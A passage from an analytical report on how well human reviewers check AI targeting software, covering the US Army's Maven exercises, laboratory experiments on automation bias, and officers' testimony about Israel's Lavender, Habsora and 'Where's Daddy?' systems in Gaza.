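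An agency would probably work down from the top of the ranking instead, as SKYNET's designers did with their 500 phones. That makes the workload manageable and should raise the share of correct flags, but it also misses more couriers. The NSA was already monitoring only 21 of those 500 phones, or about 4 per cent. The designers hoped that this was a sign of good performance "in the wild", but they had no record of which of the other 479 belonged to couriers.

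### Twenty people and two thousand

The published results for speed are more impressive than those for accuracy. Most of the speed results come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System. In the first round, in 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open on the Corps's home base, and a Marine missile system struck it. Passing the target from one system to the other took 743 minutes. Brigadier General John Cogbill said it took less than one minute by August 2024, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the first test did not go especially well, so the starting point was low. Faster transfer is useful, but it does not make the coordinates more accurate.

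The most famous result compares the Corps with the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), another CSET paper, reports that the Corps matched the cell's performance with roughly 20 people, while the cell had more than 2,000. CSIS calls this comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

Probasco's paper came out of an agreement between CSET, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the Corps. The Corps shared data from the system and let the researchers watch its training. They were therefore well informed, but they depended on the organisation whose success they were describing. Probasco does not say whether "performance" in the comparison means targets per day, minutes per target or something else. She also reports no count of wrong targets for either group.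 Her subject was how the Corps and its contractors built the software, and she deliberately left out operational details.

Others have since repeated the claim in different words. Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers managed "the same workload". In May 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, NGA's director, said they had used the software to "match and even exceed that performance", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). CSIS places the result in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. None of these accounts adds a measure that outsiders could use to check the comparison.

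The two groups also did different jobs. The 2003 cell fought a real war over a wide area, while Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, not staff of the companies that built and maintained the software. Probasco confirmed 21 of these staff and heard of as many as 70. It is unclear how many of the 2,000 did similar support work. Maven has almost certainly saved a lot of labour, since people no longer copy detections between systems by hand, but the ratio of one to a hundred is too loosely defined to rely on.

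Army leaders want to go faster still. Probasco and Whitworth both mention a goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people did nothing else and one person handled each decision, they would each have 72 seconds per target. If only five of them reviewed images, those five would each have 18 seconds per target. The Corps worked much more slowly for Ukraine in 2022, when it passed along 267 possible targets on its busiest day, Kraus writes, or about 11 an hour.

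Probasco describes soldiers exercising judgment over the software. They noticed that an algorithm performed less well when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling. This kind of oversight may be more valuable than checking each label again, because it removes the source of many errors at once. But it works only if soldiers have some other way of knowing what is on the ground, as they do in an exercise, where whoever placed the targets can tell them.

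### "Accept, accept, accept"

In Manson's book, an officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that he was an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but came round to the software, and ended up clicking to approve targets with little insight into why it had flagged them.

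Whether this shows that the check had become a formality depends, as with any approval rate, on how often the software was right, and neither account includes that figure. If nearly all the flags were tanks in open desert, the targeter had good reason to lose his scepticism. The lack of an explanation for each flag matters much more if he saw only a dot on a map than if he saw the image, since an experienced gunner can recognise a tank without knowing which pixels influenced the model.

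He is also only one person, and the number of flags he rejected is unknown. The anecdote shows that human approval in Maven can be very fast. That makes the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour more believable, but not the promise that the decisions will be high-quality.

### What a test of the reviewer would record

Throughput measures how quickly flags pass through a staff, and accuracy on a test set measures the model before anyone has reviewed its output. Neither measures what the reviewer adds. Suppose two teams receive the same 100 flags, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and each finishes in an hour:

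| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Flags approved | 70 | 70 |
| Correct flags approved | 58 | 42 |
| Wrong flags approved | 12 | 28 |

The teams have the same software, speed and approval rate, so a commander who saw only the first two rows could not tell them apart. Team A has cut the share of wrong targets from 40 per cent to 17. Team B's list is still 40 per cent wrong, the same share as if it had picked 70 flags at random, and it has also rejected 18 correct ones.

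To tell them apart, somebody needs an answer key that does not come from the model. An exercise with planted decoys, such as the trucks full of drill pipe suggested earlier, would supply one, provided that it also included targets that the model misses. Comparable groups of reviewers would work without the software, with it, and with it under greater time pressure. The test should record:

- what each person thought before seeing the label and after, to show how often the software corrected a mistake and how often it caused one;
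- how many wrong flags they approved, how many correct flags they rejected and how many targets nobody found;
- how long they took over each flag, and whether they opened the image or any other source;
- what the wrongly approved objects were, since an ambulance matters more than an empty lorry.

The mix of targets and other objects in an exercise should also be realistic. If nine out of ten flags mark real targets, a reviewer who accepts every flag will score 90 per cent and may learn to do the same in places where most flags are wrong.

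*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) reports an experiment in which people searched images for armed individuals with and without the help of a detector. The researchers counted hits and false alarms. They also recorded where people looked, so they could separate targets that a person never looked at from those that a person looked at but took for harmless. A box on the screen can draw someone's eyes to a target but may not help them recognise it. The detector did not reduce recognition errors among the better searchers. It may have reduced them among the weaker ones, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

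The 18th Airborne Corps has most of what it would need for such a test. Its exercises include practice targets, its software already handles the approvals, and Probasco writes that the programme hired a contractor, MORSE, to test the software continuously. The organisers would mainly have to add decoys and record whether each decision was correct. O'Callaghan's figure of 95 per cent suggests that the Corps measured something like this at least once, in 2021. Repeating the measurement with today's models and 18 seconds per target would show how far that result holds at the speed the Army wants.

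## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Researchers in a laboratory can decide in advance which of the machine's answers will be wrong and watch how people respond. The main experiments on military tasks ask participants for a judgment, offer them advice from software and let them change their answer. Most participants have been students or members of the public, and the tasks are far simpler than checking a target file.

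### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant checked a few features of an aircraft, such as the shape of the tail, to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

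After answering, participants in eight of the nine conditions received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Participants in the ninth condition got no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it must have contradicted the first answer about half of the time. If nearly all the changes came in rounds where it did, people gave way in slightly less than half of the disagreements.

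Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people know more about it. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

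This is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because people who changed their answer to accept a correct recommendation are counted the same way as people who changed it to accept a wrong one. A figure in the paper's appendix gives more direct evidence. For people who had done badly when practising, it compares changes that corrected a mistake with changes that made a right answer wrong. Corrections made up about 50 per cent of these changes among people with little AI background, and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. But few people scored near the top of the index, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

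Most participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, where guessing would give 2.5. A person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one described as extensively tested.

The comparison with human advisers suggests that much of this was deference to advice in general. People changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing.

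### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were correct | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 23% | 14% |
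| Changed answer after advice, according to its text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| The same, when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| The same, when the adviser was "still in testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for rounds where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates without explaining why they differ. The higher rates, in its tables, cover every round in which participants received advice. The lower rates are about half as large. The researchers may have left out some of the changes, such as those in the harder rounds, but this is a guess. In both sets, the cadets changed their minds a little over half as often as the civilians.

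The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice are easier to reconcile. The lower pair gives the mistakes as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. The higher pair comes from a statistical model that covers only the rounds where the advice was wrong, so it better measures how often participants followed wrong advice. The researchers used only the easier rounds because participants could see enough of the aircraft in them to check the advice.

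Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be, which the researchers take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is sensible when they are true, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so cadets who trusted it more gained nothing. The overconfident Air Force recogniser would probably have misled them too.

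### A figure for algorithm aversion that is probably too high

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, but the counts behind the 45 per cent figure seem to support a different interpretation.

The civilians had 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of them, or roughly 796, and the paper reports 718 cases of aversion, which would mean that civilians rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. The cadets' share is almost the same, at 229 out of about 258. Yet cadets had answered 77 per cent of the practice rounds correctly, so correct advice can't have contradicted them nearly that often.

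The likely cause is that the paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, got the same answer from the software and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer, but it also seems to count agreement as rejection. The experiment is useful evidence about people who follow wrong advice, but it provides little evidence about how many reject good advice.

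### Why the cadets did better

The cadets' greater skill at the task could explain part of the result. When advice is right only half the time, someone who is guessing does no worse on average by following it. Someone who is right 77 per cent of the time is also right in 77 per cent of disagreements with the advice, and should usually keep their answer. The cadets therefore had better reason to reject the advice, even if they were no better at judging software.

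After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, because a person who guesses will get at least three right half of the time.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference. Their model gives little support for an effect of AI exposure, because people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice after controlling for cadet status. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets who took part were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, who received a little course credit. Any of this could have made them more careful. To separate training from selection, researchers would have to train some cadets and not others, then compare them.

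The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, while the cadets took it three years later in a single country. The cadets made only 20 of the mistakes in question, so a handful more would have changed their rate noticeably. Nobody in either group was in danger, had a commander waiting, or was tired from identifying aircraft through a night shift.

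The design also does not test errors of omission. Participants always saw the aircraft and always gave an answer, so the experiment could not show whether they would have overlooked one the software had not flagged.

### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to the machine much more often. The researchers reminded participants, who played the part of a drone operator, that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian". One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

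The robot's advice was random. It also told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

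When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. This is worrying for human review because the agreement was random and so carried no information. A reviewer who records high confidence after seeing a matching label may be confident only because the label matched.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers about as often for a robot in the room as for one on a screen. In the second experiment, they reversed their answers in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box, compared with 68 per cent for a talking humanoid. Targeting software without a face or voice could therefore have a similar influence.

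Participants still used some judgment of their own. They were less likely to reverse a first answer if it was correct, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot's disagreement was more likely to dissuade them from a strike than to lead them into one.

The experiment shows how people behave when they can't check their own answers or the robot's. The symbol had disappeared, the image held no clue, and nobody told participants during the task whether they or the robot had been right. They rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and although this belief was false, it made deferring to the robot reasonable. Their position was much more like that of the night-shift analyst with a label and no video than that of an analyst who can zoom in on the truck and see the pipes. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military procedures,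 and they call for tests with military personnel.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

Missy Cummings was studying this problem with military decision aids two decades before she called recognition models brittle. The US Navy was introducing a Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight. When an urgent target appeared, a controller had to choose which of several missiles to send, considering what each would otherwise have hit.

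Her team built and tested a simple prototype of the decision aid. More automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance, and the test showed a potential for automation bias. The team concluded that designers should identify which decisions they should not automate as well as which they should. Cummings (2006) later argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that such aids also raise accountability problems, which interface designers often fail to recognise.

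The Tomahawk work matters because a choice of missile is harder to check than the identification of an aircraft. The controller has no picture that shows the right answer and must weigh distance, timing and priorities. In a related experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people under time pressure used the automation more often, but their general approach did not change significantly. Cummings also had people supervise several drones at once. When the workload was low, their way of working remained fairly robust as the software gave them more support.

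These were early prototypes, and the participants' behaviour is weak evidence of how accurately people use Maven's ranked list of weapons. But the Tomahawk tests suggest that a planner who can read a list of options may not be able to judge whether they are ranked correctly.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

Experiments with military personnel have often found too little trust in the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendation reduced the aversion.

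This experiment has the most realistic interface of the group and a large sample. Its result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically accept whatever a computer suggests, but weaker evidence about whether they catch mistakes. According to a reader's summary below the Schneier post, the main comparison was between recommendations from AI and from human analysts. Preferring the human analyst is algorithm aversion only if the AI is more reliable.

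Soldiers answering a survey also have time to think, and they know that researchers will read their answers. Israeli officers have described much quicker approvals of targets in Gaza.

Smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, several participants questioned whether a machine could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot reported following it blindly. However, people often don't know what has influenced them, and Holbrook's participants might have denied it too. The Australian Army Research Centre therefore recorded what people did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. Its researchers concluded that users may sometimes disregard an AI aid's information, although most studies assume that they will consider it.

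According to Kahn and colleagues, surveys by Paul Lushenko, an American Army officer, show that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. The cadets gave similar answers. They were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers than civilians were, and slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. These attitudes don't show how well someone will check a machine's label after already checking dozens in the same shift.

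Distrust of an algorithm can also cause errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that experienced professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. An experienced image analyst might likewise rely too little on a good detector.

The two groups of findings are compatible. Participants deferred to the machine most often in the experiments where they were unsure of their own answer and had little to check it against. Soldiers were most sceptical when the decision was a moral one or many civilians might die, which gave them their own reasons to hesitate. An analyst confirming that a blurred shape is a launcher is in a similar position to the unsure participants, and a commander weighing the risk to a clinic next door is closer to the sceptical soldiers. If this is right, a staff could examine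 the commander's decision carefully and still accept the label it depends on without much thought. No experiment has yet tested both decisions in the same targeting chain.

Even reviewers who distrust the software may approve more wrong targets in total than they would with human analysts, because the software produces so many more suggestions. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) treats the speed and scale at which software generates targets separately from how people respond to each recommendation. Suppose one in ten suggestions is wrong and reviewers can't tell which. A staff that approves 80 of 100 suggestions from human analysts will approve about eight wrong ones. If it approves only half of 1,000 suggestions from software, it will approve about 50 wrong ones.

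### Why a more accurate aid can hide more mistakes

People tend to check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. After 200 correct labels, an analyst has learned that looking closely rarely changes anything and has less practice at spotting a wrong label. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

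This finding is about consistency as well as accuracy. Seeing an aid perform poorly at times reminds people to check it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy itself increases automation bias, which goes slightly beyond what the quotation supports.

Whether a better aid also lets more mistakes through in total depends on two numbers. If software produces N labels, a share e of them is wrong and the reviewer misses a share m of the wrong ones, then:

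wrong labels approved = N × e × m

Here are three invented aids, each with 1,000 labels:

| | Older aid | Better aid | Much better aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Share of wrong labels missed | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong labels approved | 60 | 70 | 36 |

The better aid makes half as many mistakes, but the reviewer misses more than twice the share of them, so more wrong labels get through. This increase has a limit, because the much better aid makes only 40 mistakes, and even a reviewer who checks nothing will approve fewer wrong labels than before.

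A force should therefore be most careful when its software is accurate enough for staff to relax but still makes many mistakes. Maven's recent accuracy is not public, so it may be in that stage now or already past it. A reviewer adds little to a very accurate system in ordinary conditions, and this becomes dangerous when conditions change. If snow raises the error rate from 4 per cent to 40, a reviewer who still misses 90 per cent of the mistakes will approve 360 wrong labels in every 1,000 reviewed.

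The aircraft and drone experiments probably understate this effect. The advice participants received was wrong half the time and the sessions were short, so nobody had weeks of good results to make them complacent. The experiments also cannot show how quickly a reviewer would notice the snow.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A popular proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Participants in the aircraft experiments and in Holbrook's did this, but many still dropped their first answer when the software's answer differed. Answering first may still reduce deference, but these experiments can't show whether it does because none included a comparison group that saw the advice first.

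Holbrook and colleagues cite more encouraging results from Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who used "cognitive forcing functions" to reduce overtrust. These make people think before they accept advice, for example by imposing a pause or requiring them to press a button to see the advice. The test involved planning healthy meals, and nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to drone video.

Applying this to Maven would be awkward because the software mainly shows analysts where to look, and they can't identify a truck before they know it is there. One compromise would be to draw the box without the label, let the analyst identify the object and then show the software's answer. That would take longer, but it would leave a record of every case in which an analyst changed their answer after seeing the software's.

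### More evidence, and better explanations

A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can instead increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

In the Israeli experiments, explanations made participants more willing to accept recommendations, and the abstract reports that participants also evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. That is an improvement if the recommendations were good. To show that explanations help people catch mistakes, an experiment would have to include wrong recommendations with equally convincing explanations and check whether participants rejected more of them.

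An explanation also differs from a second source of information. If the software labels a truck carrying pipes a "launcher" and highlights the long tube as its reason, the analyst learns why the model made its mistake but nothing new about the load. A radar track or a clear view of the pipes would provide new information. None of the experiments with military personnel has compared these two kinds of help, although comparing them on the same set of images would be fairly easy.

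People may miss the machine's mistakes even when they have good evidence. Laboratory work on control-room tasks suggests that some people make errors of commission because they never open the other source, while others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. A button that opens the video would help only the first group.

### Planted errors and training

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. The decoy exercises suggested earlier would do the same for a targeting staff, but none of the military experiments included them. The control-room experiments suggest that they could work, because seeing a machine fail changed people's behaviour more than seeing it succeed.

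In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than they were. Too many errors planted in training could therefore teach analysts to reject correct labels, unless instructors also told them how the real software had performed.

Governments mention training more often than any other remedy, but it has the least direct evidence behind it. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit but do not show that training caused it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends standards for what users must understand about a system, and concludes from a case study of Airbus and Boeing that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Training in the particular system seems more promising than general lessons about AI, because an analyst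 who has repeatedly seen a model mislabel drill pipe knows to look for that error.

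## Testimony about the Israeli systems used in Gaza

Some of the Israeli intelligence officers who approved targets in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 have described their work to journalists, nearly always anonymously. Their testimony is the most detailed public account of human review in wartime, though the Israeli military disputes much of it.

Most of the testimony first appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language sister outlet, Local Call. The magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, reported conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. In April 2024, its *‘Lavender’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, added the accounts of six officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting tools. Some people may have spoken for both articles.

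### Habsora, which proposes buildings

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other places to attack. The military's public explanation, IDF (2024), describes a tool that combines many datasets and points analysts to physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, lists intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks among the tool's inputs. A former military leader who had worked on the software told the Post that image recognition could find tiny changes across years of satellite pictures, such as signs of a buried rocket launcher, and cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

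+972 Magazine's sources said Habsora also recommends targeting private houses where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad live, and that most of these houses have no military use. Elliott suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that if phone data, satellite images and informants' reports about one man repeatedly point to the same address, the software could propose that address, which is very probably his family's home. An analyst can look at a patch of disturbed soil and form an opinion, but a picture of the house doesn't help, because the only evidence for targeting it is the evidence against the man.

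The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post's findings, describes Gospel more broadly, as a system that collects the estimates of several algorithms for analysts to query. If scores for people feed into it, the next officer can receive an address based on a wrong score.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 operation. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that he was counting proposed targets rather than strikes. The army had set up a Targets Administrative Division in 2019, with hundreds of officers and soldiers. One of them told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to investigate targets in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. A former intelligence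 officer said that a person looks over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them".

The military's written rules are much stricter. They require an analyst to independently examine the basis of each Habsora suggestion and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the result.

### Lavender, which scores people

Woodcock and Rehak (2026) report in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resemble known militants. Three people familiar with the software told the Washington Post that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or were named in Hamas files. Human Rights Watch found similar methods in the military's publications, but cautioned that outsiders cannot see exactly which inputs Lavender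 uses. Frequent changes of address are weak evidence that someone is a fighter, because the war has driven most people in Gaza from their homes.

Rehak, a computer scientist, says the developers used positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, people supply a small number of confirmed militants and a large number of people whose status nobody has established, and the program searches the large group for people who resemble the confirmed militants. Since the data contains no confirmed civilians, the developers cannot count false positives from the data alone, and somebody has to investigate a sample of the people the program marks by hand.

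The result also depends on whom the developers count as a confirmed militant. Fortune (2024) relayed testimony that the training data included civil defence workers, who are rescue workers employed by the Hamas-run administration, but noted that it could not verify the accounts. A model that learns from their records will give high scores to other rescue workers, and a reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell why.

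Elliott, a war crimes researcher, imagines a simpler system, in which people write down the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds everyone who fits. A reviewer could at least look up a written rule. On either account, someone has to decide how closely a person must match. Officers told +972 and the Guardian that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, loosened the settings in the first weeks of the war, and Elliott reports that four of them put the resulting list at 37,000 people. Rehak adds that the army lowered the threshold on days when it had aircraft ready but had run out of targets. He and Woodcock, a legal researcher, worked mainly from published journalism, so their accounts are not independent confirmation.

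During those weeks, according to +972 Magazine, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and were not required to check thoroughly why the software had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence.

### "Where's Daddy?", which signals that a marked person is home

According to The Conversation's summary of the testimony, the third system tracks people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they enter their homes. Abraham's sources said the army usually attacked at night, with the whole family present, because it was easier to locate people at home. One officer, quoted by Common Dreams, said it was "much easier to bomb a family's home".

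The system's inputs include phone surveillance. *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, features 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that, according to the film, the army also used what children said to confirm that their father was home. One soldier described doing this with a 12-year-old girl's hacked phone.

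The alert gives the location of a phone or a voice, and an officer has to infer where the man is. Another soldier in the film described a strike on an apartment after the father had gone out and left his phone behind. His two young daughters were still inside, and the soldier said that both died. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) retells the case without connecting it to "Where's Daddy?" by name, but any system that tracks phones can make this mistake. Even a classifier that identified militants perfectly would not have prevented it, since the father may well have been one.

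Little is known about what anyone checked between the alert and the bombing. An officer could have asked for a drone to confirm that the target had arrived, or for a second check just before the bomb was released. The military's public explanation covers Habsora and Lavender in detail but does not mention "Where's Daddy?".

### Twenty seconds

The best-known claim about Lavender comes from one officer, who said they spent 20 seconds on each target and handled "dozens of them every day", according to the Guardian's report as reposted by Ednews. The officer said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the extract of Abraham's article in Longreads (2024), the officer used the 20 seconds to check that the marked person was male.

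Later accounts broadened the claim. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in the plural, and Rehak calls it the maximum that supervisors spent. The figure comes from one officer describing their own habit, which supports neither version. Other insiders also described hasty approval but did not say how long it took.

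Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 people adds up to 206 hours. The table shows what longer reviews would have required, assuming that someone reviews each person once, that the whole list takes three weeks, and that each reviewer does nothing else for ten hours a day:

| Time per person | Total hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 15 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 88 |

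The length of the list did not by itself force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. The army had hundreds of people in its targets division alone, enough on paper to spend half an hour on each person listed, though they also had buildings to investigate and some checks would have needed a translator or another agency's records. The officer's own figures also suggest that the workload did not require such short reviews. If "dozens" means 50 a day, the reviews took 17 minutes of the officer's day. Either something other than the workload kept them short, or the 20 seconds covered only one part of handling a target.

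RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts as causes that probably combined. The testimony contains some evidence for the first two. One officer trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, and said the machine's coldness "made it easier". Another, quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, described superiors shouting, "bring us more targets". The officers said that before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off.

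### How many entries were wrong

The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Woodcock and Rehak trace the figure to one internal test done by hand, which nobody outside the army has audited. If that rate holds for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants even by the army's definition.

That total is uncertain. Nobody has published the data behind the test, and a small sample would leave a wide margin of error. If analysts had checked 200 randomly chosen entries and found 20 wrong, the true number of errors in the whole list could plausibly be anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,500. The result also depends on when the test was done. Suppose the army first marked the 20,000 people with the highest scores, 5 per cent of them wrongly, and then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, 16 per cent of them wrongly. The overall error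 rate would be 10 per cent, but a test done before the change would have found 5 per cent. The 10 per cent figure also excludes anyone whom the army's definition wrongly counted as a militant, such as a rescue worker.

Checking that a person is male would have removed few of these errors. The groups' armed wings consist almost entirely of men, so the check can only identify women, who are probably on the list by mistake. If 370 of the 3,700 wrong entries were women, removing them all would leave 3,330 and lower the error rate from 10 per cent to 9.1. The reviewer would have no way to notice a man who had a militant's old phone number or the same name as a militant cousin.

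None of this shows how many people were killed by mistake. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and the public evidence does not show how many of the 37,000 people it did attack.

### The military's account

The Israeli military published its explanation in June 2024 and updated it on 19 October 2026. It calls Lavender "a general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Inclusion in the database is not enough to make someone a target. According to IDF, the procedure has these stages:

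1. A trained intelligence analyst identifies the target, using the tools only as aids.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
3. Other specialists contribute operational, legal and humanitarian assessments.
4. An operational commander decides whether to strike.
5. Before each attack, staff take feasible precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of that particular strike.

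The Israeli military says that its rules forbid approving strikes by category and that the tools make analysts' work more precise. It calls reports that AI selects targets autonomously "completely false". But +972 Magazine's main claim, based on officers' testimony, was that a person approved each target and that this approval often meant very little.

Calling Lavender a database does not rule out the scoring that insiders describe, because a database can store scores that a learned model has calculated. The military went further in April 2024, when it denied to the Guardian that it uses AI to identify "terrorist operatives". This denial is hard to reconcile with the methods Human Rights Watch found in military publications, unless "identify" means a final decision by an analyst.

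Elliott argues that the two sides mostly agree on what the tools do. He thinks the military describes the process as designed, while the insiders describe how people used it in the first weeks. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. The updated explanation still contains no typical review time, rejection rate or error rate.

Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics whom Elliott cites, defend the process. They say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers later examine the software's suggestions in a "target room" and sometimes reject them. If so, a 20-second check might be only a first sort. Elliott doubts that this later review could keep up. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he assumes that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have given each lawyer about 17 minutes per target.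 He also objects to Fire Factory, a planning tool that IEMed (2025) says the army first used in combat in 2021. It appears to combine developing a target with choosing the weapon, and Elliott thinks separate staffs should handle these tasks.

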